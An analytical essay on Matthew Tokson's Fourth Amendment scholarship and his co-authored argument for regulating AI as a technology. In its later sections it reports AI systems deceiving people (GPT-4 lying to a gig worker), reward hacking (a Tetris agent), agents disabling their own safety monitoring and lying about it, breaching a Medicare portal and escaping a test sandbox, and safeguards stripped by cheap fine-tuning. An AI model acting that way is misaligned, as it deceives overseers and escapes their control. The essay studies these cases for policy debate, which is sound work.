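# Matthew Tokson on Regulating AI and Its Catastrophic Risks

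## Matthew Tokson and his work on automated searches

Matthew Tokson is an American law professor who writes about AI regulation and the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that limits government searches and seizures. Lawfare's contributor profile, *Matthew Tokson*, lists a law degree from the University of Chicago, Supreme Court clerkships for Justices David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, and his current post as professor of law at the University of Utah. He has taught there since 2017. In January 2025 he began a seminar on the law of AI. Its topics include algorithmic bias, autonomous weapons and catastrophic risk, according to Wilcox (2025) in *Law of artificial intelligence*.

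Most of his published work is about privacy. His publication list at the University of Utah includes "Knowledge and Fourth Amendment Privacy" (2016) and several articles on *Carpenter v. United States*, a landmark Supreme Court case on phone tracking. He later wrote about AI in "Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence" (2024), with Yonathan Arbel and Albert Lin, and in *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2025), on AI policing. But he had already asked in 2011 whether people give up their privacy when they hand information to a machine and no human reads it.

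### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" and requires probable cause for a warrant, but it does not define a search. *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection* (Bomboy, 2026) reprints its full text. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), which concerned a public phone booth, courts have mostly asked whether the government violated an expectation of privacy that society would accept as reasonable. Physical intrusion on some kinds of property also counts as a search. The definition matters because the amendment does not restrict information-gathering that falls outside it, so police need neither a warrant nor a reason to do it.

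Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to others. The doctrine began with cases about suspects who talked to undercover agents and informers. The Supreme Court reasoned that these suspects took the risk that the listener would repeat what they said. Tokson (2024), in *Government Purchases of Private Data*, calls that assumption plausible in face-to-face cases. The doctrine became controversial when the Court extended it to business records in the 1970s, including a customer's bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and the phone numbers a suspect had dialed in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). The Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment Third-Party Doctrine* describes the Court's reasoning that each customer had exposed the information to a company and assumed the risk that the company would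 pass it to the government.

In *Smith*, switching equipment handled the numbers, and no employee listened for them. Smith conceded that he would have had no claim if a human operator had connected his calls. In a few sentences, the Court said it saw no reason to rule differently just because the phone company had automated the operator's job.

In *Carpenter* (2018), the Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine to cell-site records, which show the towers a phone has connected to and so roughly where its user has been. Investigators had obtained a suspect's records without a warrant, and the Court held that this was a search. Tokson identifies several reasons in the opinion. The records reveal a great deal about a person's life, they are enormous in quantity, and police can get them cheaply. A phone also sends its location without any act by the user, and a person can hardly live a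 normal life without one.

The Court did not say how much weight each reason carries, so the lower courts had to decide. Tokson studied their decisions from 2018 to 2021 empirically in "The Aftermath of Carpenter" (2022). Courts had applied the case in hundreds of decisions, and they disagreed about automatic disclosure. As he summarizes it in the 2024 article, judges who wanted to keep a strict third-party doctrine relied heavily on that factor, while others treated it as one among several or ignored it. Courts largely ignored or rejected the idea that the number of people a technique exposes should matter. He thinks a test built from the *Carpenter* factors may someday replace the vaguer question about reasonable expectations. Automatic disclosure, however, concerns how data leaves the user and has no bearing on who or what then reads it.

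### Data that only a machine reads

Tokson's 2011 article, *Automation and the Fourth Amendment*, starts from the fact that internet users expose nearly everything they do online, including emails and search terms, to the companies that serve them. Many scholars had assumed that the third-party doctrine therefore left all of this information unprotected. Tokson responds that automated equipment ordinarily handles it from end to end, and no person sees it. He argues that courts had begun treating such equipment as equivalent to a human being without discussing whether it is.

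In reply to *Smith*, Tokson argues that the third-party doctrine removes protection because a person who discloses something has already lost privacy in it. Losing privacy requires a human observer under the main theories of privacy and the Fourth Amendment cases as he reads them, and a mail server is not human. People who expose information only to automated systems therefore suffer "no cognizable loss of privacy", so the doctrine's reason for removing protection doesn't apply.

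He supports this with a survey of internet users and other evidence about their behavior, and concludes that they distinguish sharply between disclosure to humans and disclosure to machines. The 2024 article repeats the finding and adds a poll by the law professor Christopher Slobogin, in which respondents rated gathering anonymous records as less intrusive than gathering records with names attached. This evidence is relevant because the legal test depends on what society accepts as reasonable, but it doesn't seem decisive to me.

 

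A person may worry less about software than about a nosy employee and still assume that police can get the data by asking. The software that respondents had in mind around 2010 was also much simpler than a system that can read a whole mailbox and report on it in plain English.

Suppose a patient emails her doctor. Her email provider's software scans the message for viruses and files it, but no employee opens it. Police then ask the provider for a copy without a warrant. If *Smith* governs, the software is treated like a human clerk, so the patient has exposed her message to the company and there is no search. In Tokson's view, no one at the company has read the message. The police officer would be the first outsider to read it, and doing so would invade the patient's privacy and require a warrant.

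In a similar real case in 2021, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that police violated a Google user's rights by opening email attachments that an automated system had flagged as child pornography (Lancaster, 2021, *9th Circuit*). The dispute was about how far police may go beyond a search that a private company has already made. The result fits Tokson's intuition about the first human reader, but the court did not need his theory to reach it.

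The contrary position is that giving information to a third party is a disclosure whether the recipient is a person or a machine. Holland (2018), who dislikes the result, describes this as existing law: the doctrine covers information exposed to a third party even when that party is a computing system. Its best-known academic defender, Orin Kerr, would base the doctrine on consent instead of expectations of privacy (Murphy 2009). If consent is the basis, the user's decision to hand over the information matters regardless of whether the company uses clerks or servers, and the company can switch between them without telling anyone. If the constitutional right depended on a person seeing the information, it would change with a firm's staffing, and police requesting a record could not know in advance whether an employee had ever looked at it. Kerr and Nojeim, in *The Data Question*, debate the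 doctrine using the example of a suspected thief who leaves written records of the crime in a friend's desk, and a defender of the doctrine would be unlikely to ask whether the friend had read them.

This is a serious objection to the machine argument. Tokson has a better answer in the law of rented property, which he discusses in 2011 and develops in 2024. A landlord cannot consent to a police search of a tenant's home, and a hotel guest keeps Fourth Amendment rights in a room that maids and repairmen routinely enter. Access by others in the normal course of business does not end protection in those settings. This answer does not depend on the difference between people and machines, because it works even if an employee occasionally looks.

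### Buying data instead of getting a warrant

*Carpenter* requires a warrant when police demand location records from a phone company, but it left open whether they could buy similar records. Phone apps for weather, shopping and games collect their users' locations, data brokers gather this data, and specialized vendors sell agencies a service for searching it. Immigration and Customs Enforcement bought licenses from one vendor, Venntel, on August 7, 2018, about six weeks after the *Carpenter* decision. Tokson thinks the agency was probably trying to avoid the ruling. The timing suggests this, but he also reports that the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service had used Venntel since 2017, so the market existed before the ruling.

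The agency used the data to find a smuggling tunnel that came up in a closed Kentucky Fried Chicken restaurant in San Luis, Arizona. During a murder investigation, Missouri's highway patrol used a cheaper service called Fog Reveal to reconstruct a month of one phone user's movements. The user was the victim's babysitter, who had nothing to do with the killing.

Government lawyers defend these purchases by arguing that the data is commercially available and that police may buy what anyone may buy. Tokson disputes that the data is commercially available. Venntel and its competitors sell to government agencies and try hard to avoid public notice. Fog Reveal costs at least $7,500 a year. Advertisers do buy location data, but in large anonymized blocks unsuited to following one person. He acknowledges an exception. A Catholic nonprofit spent millions of dollars on data from dating apps to expose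 gay priests, so a determined private buyer could track individuals, at least for a time.

He argues that such cases should not matter. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police used a thermal camera to detect the heat of marijuana lamps inside a house. Anyone could buy or rent such a camera, yet the Court held that this was a search because the technology was not in "general public use". In *Bond v. United States* (2000), it held that an agent conducted a search by squeezing a bus passenger's bag, even though another passenger might have handled it. Tokson concludes from these rulings that police cannot rely on what members of the public could do but generally don't. This is a good argument for the present market, but it also means that protection could shrink if tracking services became a common consumer product. He notes that many scholars criticize the *Kyllo* test for that reason.

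Tokson also thinks that paying for the data changes nothing. If Venntel sold thermal images of homes, an agency could not escape *Kyllo* by buying them. Kerr replies that a company shares authority over its users' data and can agree to hand it over, much as one roommate can let police into a shared house when the other is out. Tokson says the comparison fails because both roommates live in the house, whereas the data does not record the app company's own private life. He again compares the company and its users to a landlord and tenant. The first federal decision on such a purchase, *Cooper v. Hutcheson* (2020), supported his position. A Missouri court treated a vendor that sold tracking to a sheriff's department as acting for the state. But the court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations, and the vendor had located phones through cell towers rather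 than through apps their owners had chosen to install.

That difference matters to the government's other defense, that app users consented. Tokson answers that they did not consent to the sale of their data. The Weather Channel app asked for location access to provide personalized local forecasts, and the prompt didn't mention selling the data. In one study of 4,866 software purchasers, seven opened the user agreement, for a median of sixty seconds. Nor does a contract between a customer and a company settle Fourth Amendment rights. The Supreme Court has held that an unauthorized driver can keep those rights in a rental car despite a breach of the rental agreement. Many apps also collect data in the background, and refusing permission can make them useless. Tokson's argument is weaker for apps that people open specifically to share their location, such as Uber, and he concedes that the disclosure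 is active in those cases.

The 2024 article is in tension with the 2011 one on one point. If only a human observer can invade privacy, as the 2011 article holds, then an agency that buys a database and leaves it unread has not invaded anyone's privacy. Tokson raises this implication in a footnote but does not accept it. He would treat the purchase itself as the search, partly because *Carpenter* treats acquisition that way and partly because courts could hardly monitor who looks at data once the government holds it. These are sensible practical reasons, but they do not explain why the earlier principle stops applying when the machine belongs to the government.

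Even if Tokson is right about all of this, few judges will get to rule on it. Babel Street, which sells a tracker called Locate X, contractually forbids agencies from mentioning its data in legal proceedings. Agencies use purchased data for leads and then build the case from other evidence. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of Kerr's recent book, attributes the scarcity of cases to this secrecy. Tokson suggests public-records lawsuits, a right for defendants to learn of every search that led to the evidence against them, and legislation such as the proposed Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act.

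### The geofence ruling

The Supreme Court returned to location data in 2026. A man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019, and police obtained a geofence warrant, which directs a company to identify the phones present in an area at a given time. The warrant covered a 150-meter radius during the hour around the robbery. Google searched its Location History records and, after two rounds of narrowing, named three users, including Okello Chatrie.

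In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided on June 29, the Supreme Court held that police had conducted a search when they acquired Chatrie's location data. The vote was 6 to 3, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, with Justice Elena Kagan writing for the majority and Justice Samuel Alito arguing in dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy. *Carpenter* had dealt with days or months of records from a phone carrier. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that *Chatrie* raised the question of whether acquiring a few hours of data from a technology company was also a search. The Court refused to set a minimum, and noted that Location History places a phone within about twenty meters and records its location about 720 times a day, compared with 101 for the records in *Carpenter*.

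The ruling most strongly supports Tokson's answer on consent. Chatrie had opted in to Location History, and the government argued that this made his disclosure voluntary. The Court called the argument meritless because Google repeatedly prompts users to turn the service on and often warns that their devices will not "work correctly" without it. Tokson had made nearly the same point in 2024 about a Samsung phone that warned users that basic features might fail if they denied location permission. It is now much harder for an agency to argue that app users consented by tapping "Accept".

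The Court reached a conclusion close to Tokson's 2011 position on automation, but for different reasons. It reasoned that people who keep a location history with Google have not shared it in any ordinary sense, because they do not intend the company to look at it. It compared the data to emails and documents that users regard as their own even when Google stores them. That reasoning favors the patient writing to her doctor. But according to the official summary, the opinion relies on how revealing the data is and what its owner intended, and gives no weight to whether a human at Google had looked at it.

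The Court did not decide in *Chatrie* whether a willing seller makes a difference, because police had compelled Google to produce the records. The ruling therefore leaves intact Kerr's argument about shared authority and the claim that police may buy what is on the market. Chatrie himself may gain little. The trial judge thought the warrant plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence under an exception for police who act in good faith. The justices sent the case back for a decision on whether the warrant was reasonable, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). The appeals court has since taken up that question, according to Reason's *The Fourth Circuit Returns to Chatrie*.

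## The case for regulating AI as a technology

In his work on searches, Tokson considers what police may do with existing technology. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he and fellow law professors Yonathan Arbel of the University of Alabama and Albert Lin of the University of California, Davis, address an earlier stage, when companies are still building the systems. They argue that the continued development of AI endangers society as a whole, and conclude that government should regulate AI as a technology in addition to regulating particular uses of it.

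The authors use "systemic" to mean regulation at the level of the technology, including research and development. They note in a footnote that some scholars instead use the word to contrast general rules with individual rights. In hiring, for example, an application-level rule governs how an employer may use software that screens résumés. A systemic rule also applies to the company that trained the underlying model, before any employer has bought the software. The authors do not want to ban AI research, and they expect many application-level rules to remain useful.

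### Harms and the alignment problem

They say AI use already causes discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. Amazon's hiring algorithm, for example, downgraded women because its data came from years when the company mostly hired men. They also list future harms that they consider plausible but do not claim to predict with certainty, including mass unemployment, autonomous weapons, terrorism, totalitarian government and a collapse of trust in elections. They care most about cumulative effects. A scammer who clones a voice robs one family, but if anyone can clone a voice cheaply, people may stop trusting phone calls.

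A system can also do harm that nobody intended. The alignment problem, which remains unsolved, is how to make AI systems pursue what people want rather than unintended goals. By the authors' account, one designer rewarded a Tetris-playing program for staying in the game as long as possible, and it learned to pause the game forever. The designer wanted good play but rewarded staying in the game, which usually accompanies it. The authors call this the problem of goal specification and compare it to drafting a contract, since nobody can list everything a painter must avoid while painting a house white. A more capable system has more ways to meet the stated goal without doing what its designer wanted.

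The other two parts of their account concern more capable systems. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and controlling resources, because these help with almost any goal. The Tetris program could do nothing outside its game, but an agent with the same goal and control of the building's electricity would have a reason to stop anyone from switching off the console. The orthogonality thesis, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that an agent's abilities and values are independent. If so, greater skill at Tetris would not lead the program to pursue what its designer intended.

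The Tetris example is good evidence of the first problem but only illustrates the others. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that game-playing agents exploit badly chosen scores, but they expect agents built this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

Arbel and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence was limited in 2024. They did not consider a large-scale AI calamity highly likely, and considered an existential catastrophe less likely still. They saw "relatively little evidence" of power-seeking in the models of the time. They thought the evidence of deception was stronger, and cited a test in which GPT-4 told a gig worker that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

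Developers have since disclosed much more. Fortune (October 2026) reported in "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents..." that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026. In June, one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor, Information Age (November 2026) reported in "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach". The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites this breach and a May incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared code, as examples of the risk that such incidents go unreported. On October 20, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC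 News (October 2026) in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring".

Weakening a monitor is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, since an agent that nobody can stop is more likely to finish its task. But OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for the behavior, which could be "benign" over-persistence. Reading too much into instructions during one task is also different from accumulating power across many tasks. The authors' 2024 remark now understates the evidence that agents will take forbidden steps to complete a task, but the evidence for a lasting drive toward power is still much weaker.

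### Four reasons for systemic regulation

The authors do not expect companies to solve these problems voluntarily. They rely partly on Kolt (2024), who points out that leading labs face pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause. This supports some kind of regulation, and the authors give four reasons why it should be systemic.

They argue first that many risks are inherent in the technology and exist wherever it operates. One of their examples is an algorithm that ranks people using historical data and so tends to repeat past discrimination. But this happens when a bank or an employer uses the algorithm, and discrimination law can apply to both. A highly capable autonomous system is a better example. If its developers cannot predict what it will do, it could cause harm during testing, before it has any customers and before a rule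 about uses applies.

Their second reason is efficiency. Writing a separate law for each harm would be slow and expensive and would leave gaps, while a single review before release could catch several problems at once. The savings depend on how much a reviewer can learn from the system alone. Narayanan and Kapoor object that developers cannot foresee every setting where customers will use a general-purpose model, so the law may make them responsible for risks they cannot manage.

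Third, developers lose control of a model once others have copies. Users downloaded BERT, a popular language model, 38 million times in February 2024 alone, and a model running on a home computer leaves little trace. The article opens with an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked a Meta model how to acquire the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training that removed its safeguards, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice. The article acknowledges that getting instructions is not the hardest part of making a bioweapon. Even so, this seems to be the strongest of the four reasons, at least for models that anyone can download. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can still watch for misuse and cut off a customer.

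Their last reason for systemic regulation is that it would act as a catch-all for harms nobody can foresee. Models acquire abilities that surprise the people who trained them, so laws written for known harms will miss new ones. But reviewers face a version of the same problem, because they have to decide what to test for. They could check whether a system generally follows instructions and accepts correction, which would help with some dangers nobody has identified yet.

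### Three rival views

IBM asked the Senate for nearly the opposite in May 2023. Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, wanted "different rules for different risks" and rules for specific uses rather than for the technology itself, according to the IAPP's *US Senate hearing showcases consensus for AI guardrails*. The same model can recommend a restaurant or help decide who gets a loan, and lawmakers have reason to care much more about the loan. Arbel and colleagues call this use-based approach "myopic".

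Narayanan and Kapoor defend a focus on uses in much more depth. They give the example of an attacker who uses AI to collect facts from social media and then write a persuasive email to a company's employee. A marketer would ask the model for the same things, so a restriction on the model will either block the marketer or miss the attacker, whereas email filters and browser protections work against fraudulent messages from any source. They make the same argument about catastrophic risks. They call misalignment on that scale "speculative" because further research could show that the true risk is zero. They also argue that restricting who may build powerful AI would concentrate it in a few companies and limit people's freedom because of beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

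The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) prefers resilience, meaning preparation that limits the damage from a shock whatever its cause. It suggests better screening of orders for synthetic biological material and security help for hospitals, schools and power grids. It argues that restricting the best models would gain only a few months, because freely available models catch up that quickly. It also concedes that governments have done little about resilience so far, because the work requires many agencies and legislators to cooperate. That weakens the case for resilience over regulation, since neither protects anyone unless governments act.

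The 2026 incidents also pose a problem for one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. They expect organizations to trust an AI system with consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably in less important ones, but a breach gives an agent access that the owner never granted. The effects in Australia were minor, however, and their approach relies on defenses in the surrounding systems to keep such effects small.

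Other critics want lawmakers to address only present harms. These harms have identifiable victims, and legislators have limited time. A company can also talk about extinction while fighting rules that would bind it now. Arbel and colleagues themselves accuse Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, of doing this. They cite a 2023 *Nature* editorial that argues against discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

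Accelerationists want AI to develop faster. Their best argument is that delay also harms people, including patients who would have benefited from earlier diagnosis. Brookings' *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (2024) adds that incentives to innovate are usually too weak already, and that overly strong regulation weakens them further and reduces experimentation. National rivalry can also lead people who take the dangers seriously to oppose slowing down. The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI is exceptional and concludes that the United States must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones.

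Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, disputes the claim that stricter digital regulation inevitably harms innovation. But her main examples are privacy, antitrust and content rules. Requiring approval before training a model could have quite different effects.

### Is it a false choice?

In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) decline to choose between addressing present and future harms. They give the example of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The tests can reveal toxic outputs today, and they also show how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations and how easily someone could manipulate it. They also expect a political benefit, because fear of catastrophe may win over legislators who do not normally worry about privacy or discrimination,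 and once a law exists, Congress can amend it to cover new dangers.

They are right that a legislature can address both kinds of harm, for example by passing one law against AI fraud and another on autonomous weapons. Their comparison with climate change is less convincing. Greenhouse gases cause both today's damage and what is expected later, so a single policy helps with both. A biased hiring program and an agent that weakens its own monitoring have much less in common.

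Some measures also reduce one danger while making another worse. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, freely releasing powerful models spreads power and helps defenders if AI is an ordinary technology, but it could release a system that nobody can control. Lawmakers who care about both dangers still have to decide whether to allow such releases.

The evidence on political coalitions mostly goes against the authors. Narayanan and Kapoor write that skeptics of catastrophic risk came together in 2024, especially during the fight over California's AI safety bill. That bill was based on catastrophic risk, and it helped to organize the opposition. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, describes writers who agree that AI could kill thousands or millions of people and that targeted regulation is necessary, but oppose the actual bills.

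Rejecting the division between present and future AI doesn't commit anyone to systemic regulation. Herbosch (2026), in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, also criticizes the division but recommends narrow procedural safeguards, such as documentation and clear accountability, built on existing law. The authors still need their four reasons to show that these safeguards would be too little.

### Precaution and the worst case

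Arbel and colleagues think regulation passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. They compare AI to coal, nuclear power and research on deadly viruses, which are valuable but dangerous without rules. Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, which complicates this test. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, warns that ignoring a possible catastrophe because no one can quantify it could seriously skew the analysis.

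The authors therefore add an argument from uncertainty. They point out that AI's benefits are unpredictable too, in reply to the possible objection that unpredictable risks do not justify regulation. They cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which no one can assign probabilities. They also cite Richard Posner, a judge and scholar of law and economics, who was writing about bioterrorism and called only for "serious consideration" of more prevention against uncertain catastrophes. The authors go further and recommend maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

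Sunstein (2020), their source for the maximin rule, says in *Maximin* that it is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce well-being. He finds it attractive under four conditions. One is that the worst cases are very bad and "not improbable", in which case ordinary cost-benefit analysis may favor eliminating them anyway.

A simple example shows what maximin recommends. The numbers below are invented, and they assume that regulation greatly reduces the damage from a disaster.

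| Policy | Result if AI goes well | Result if disaster strikes | Worst result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No regulation | +100 | −1000 | −1000 |
| Regulation | +60 | −50 | −50 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability of disaster. The expected value of no regulation is 100(1 − *p*) − 1000*p*, or 100 − 1100*p*. For regulation it is 60(1 − *p*) − 50*p*, or 60 − 110*p*. The two are equal when 990*p* = 40, which makes *p* about 4%. Above that, regulation has the higher expected value, and it also beats the ban until *p* reaches about 55%.

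Maximin compares only the last column and doesn't use *p*, so it leads to the ban, which the authors reject. They also call a calamity not highly likely. That is a rough judgment about probability, and it is hard to reconcile with a rule meant for cases where nobody can judge the probability. "Not highly likely" could mean 1% or 8%, and in this example the better policy is different at each.

The authors anticipate the objection that maximin would sacrifice AI's benefits, and they make four replies:

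- Many of the benefits bring harms with them, as when growth comes from displacing workers, and regulation need not stop every use of AI.
- Avoiding extinction can justify giving up enormous gains, because human existence is already valuable and people will keep innovating without super-capable AI.
- Regulators could relax the rules in an emergency, for instance if people needed AI to deal with an approaching asteroid.
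- There is a moral duty to err on the side of caution, and later generations can still choose to speed up.

These are fairly good arguments against leaving AI unregulated, but they don't explain why the authors stop at regulation. If avoiding extinction justifies giving up enormous gains, it may justify a ban. The authors' closing comparison has the same problem. They write that it is best not to board a plane when there is deep uncertainty about whether it is safe, but refusing to board corresponds to a ban. An aviation comparison in a Lawfare article fits regulation better. The Federal Aviation Administration approves a new airplane before it flies, and other rules cover pilots, maintenance and passengers.

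If a ban left people unable to stop an asteroid, as in the earlier example, its worst result would also be extinction, and maximin would rank it equal to the alternatives. Sunstein objects more generally in *The Paralyzing Principle* that there are risks on all sides, so a policy of avoiding every risk forbids every step, including doing nothing. Maximin would also rank regulation equal to no regulation if regulation made extinction less likely without ruling it out, because the worst result of each would be the same.

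Other decision rules support the paper's conclusion better. Minimax regret picks the policy that could fall short of the best alternative by the least. In the example, no regulation could be 1000 points worse than a ban, and a ban could be 100 points worse than no regulation. Regulation could be at most 50 points worse than either, so it is the choice under this rule, which doesn't use probabilities. Different invented numbers could change that result. Expected value can also favor regulation when disaster is unlikely, if the disaster is bad enough. If the loss without regulation were −10,000 instead of −1000, regulation would be better than no regulation once the probability of disaster passed about 0.4%.

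The point about later generations does not depend on maximin either. A society that moves slowly can speed up later, but nobody can reverse an extinction. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, starts from similar uncertainty and recommends building government's capacity to respond to a broad range of scenarios. The irreversibility of extinction is a good reason for caution, but waiting also does irreversible harm. If faster AI research would have produced a cure sooner, speeding up later cannot help the patients who die before it arrives.

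## The rules and institutions the authors propose

To regulate AI as a technology, Arbel and colleagues propose seven principles for domestic law, a role for lawsuits, and a range of international tools. These proposals address who will check a system, when, and what they may forbid. They do not include a draft statute, and they leave some large questions open, including which companies would need a license.

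### Licensing from design to release

The authors mainly propose ex ante oversight, which means review or approval before a company builds or releases a system. They think ex post enforcement, meaning penalties or lawsuits after the fact, is useful but insufficient. Courts are overworked, cases move slowly, harm from AI is often hard to trace to one wrongdoer, and the penalties may be too small to deter anyone. A licensing regime could require a company to get permission before it develops a new system or applies AI in a new context. The company might have to justify its plans on grounds such as safety, accuracy, nondiscrimination and resilience in a disaster.

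The authors want oversight to cover architecture, objectives, training runs, testing and deployment, but they say little about what a regulator would do at each stage. Suppose a company wants to build an agent to run a city's water pumps. The process might go like this:

- At the design stage, the regulator would look at the agent's structure and the equipment it could control. The authors suggest excluding elements that would let a system control the reporting of its own training progress.
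- The regulator would ask whether the objective matches what the city wants. If the company rewarded the agent only for saving electricity, the agent might let the water pressure fall.
- During training, the company would have to follow the best available alignment practices and keep records that an inspector could check.
- In testing, it would show how the agent behaves when, say, a sensor fails.
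- At release, the regulator could approve control of the pumps but refuse control of the chlorine. The authors like licensing partly because it can allow valuable, low-risk uses while prohibiting dangerous ones. A license could also require the company to maintain and update the agent.

Their example of an error during development comes from OpenAI, whose researchers were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly. Training was supposed to maximize *r* − *βd*, where *r* is the rating, *d* is the distance between the model's text and ordinary language, and *β* sets how much the distance matters. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, so training in effect maximized −*r* − *βd*. The model still wrote fluent text, but of the kind people would rate worst. The researchers had told their raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model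 learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the error only when it had finished.

Arbel and colleagues think this should count as a major accident. A regulator who reviewed the design and objectives would probably have missed it, because the plan was sound and the mistake was in the code. A rule about training could have helped, for example by requiring an automatic stop when ratings collapse or a person on duty overnight. Testing would have caught the problem, since anyone who read a few outputs would have seen it. But the researchers noticed it themselves while the model was still in the laboratory. The example therefore supports monitoring and accident reporting more than licensing.

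A more recent case gives the authors stronger support. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in-house in July 2026 when the models broke out of the test environment and into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Approval at release would have come too late, because the harm happened during testing.

### Can anyone judge an application?

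Licensing AI depends on having good tests. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues examine whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) notes that AI has no widely adopted technical standards or certification regimes, that trade secrets conflict with audits, and that courts and agencies often lack mature standards for judging probabilistic technical evidence. An aviation regulator can check a wing against a known load, but there is no agreed equivalent for testing whether an AI agent will deceive its operators.

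One reply is that the applicant should bear the burden of proof. But if no adequate test exists, no applicant can meet it, and the license requirement becomes a ban on the most capable systems, which the authors say they do not want. A more modest reply is that regulators can already check some things, such as whether a company guards its model files, stops a training run when something goes wrong, and reports accidents. Such checks would have helped in the OpenAI case, but they would not show whether a finished system is safe.

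In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield propose that private regulators do much of the work of regulating AI. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators, which would compete to sell their services to AI companies. The government would hold all of them to the same public goals, so they are not supposed to compete on how well they achieve those goals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which builds on Clark and Hadfield's work, adds that AI agents could let small teams do much more regulatory work than they can today.

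Private regulators could probably hire experts and develop new tests faster than a government agency. But to judge whether they were succeeding, the government would still need some of the expertise it supposedly lacks. A company that chooses its own regulator also has a reason to choose a lenient one. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits and binding government standards. This division of labor seems sensible, because private auditors can do the testing while public officials decide how much risk is acceptable.

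Critics also worry that licensing protects dominant companies. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* points out that certification and continuous audits have high fixed costs, which large companies can bear more easily than new ones. The authors' wording makes this problem worse, because if every application of AI "in a new context" could require approval, a small clinic might need permission to use a chatbot for scheduling. Lawmakers can reduce the burden by regulating only the largest developers, but then a small company with a dangerous model escapes review.

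Established companies can also shape the rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulator, as a reason the law should not chase new technology. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the main House bill and wrote that it arguably made dangerous releases harder to stop. Anthropic said it would rewrite the bill's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough", according to The Next Web (October 2026) in "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash". The criticism here was that an incumbent wanted rules that were too weak. Capture is a reason to watch who writes the rules, but it doesn't show that having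 no rules would be better.

### Research, risky practices and the states

Because competition gives companies little incentive to invest in safety, Arbel and colleagues want government grants for alignment research and suggest that legislation could require AI developers to invest "significant resources" in it. They do not give a figure or say what work would count. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways but also makes it a better product, so a company could meet a loosely written requirement by relabeling work it was going to do anyway.

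They also recommend using several kinds of regulation, so that the failure of one does not lead to catastrophe. They want tighter limits on the most dangerous practices, and single out AI that improves itself recursively, AI that modifies its own source code, highly autonomous AI, and AI with access to many physical tools. They consider attempts to build these well suited to precautionary regulation or prohibition. In 2024 they could point only to preliminary versions. Companies now sell autonomous agents as ordinary products, so a ban on highly autonomous AI would cover much more today.

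The authors are cautious about publicly releasing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run a copy of it. They accept that smaller, vetted models can help independent researchers. But people have trained released models on toxic and racist posts and built others to write malware. Since developers lose control of released copies, it makes sense to review a release of weights more strictly than a hosted service.

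Finally, they want states to experiment so that other states and the federal government can learn from the results. States can often add their own restrictions to those in federal law, but Congress can also override (preempt) state rules.

### Lawsuits as warning and deterrent

The authors consider lawsuits insufficient but still useful. Lawsuits can give early warning of a problem, because an injured person can bring it to public notice without waiting for a legislature. They can also deter harm, since a developer that expects to pay for it has a reason to test its system and secure its data before release.

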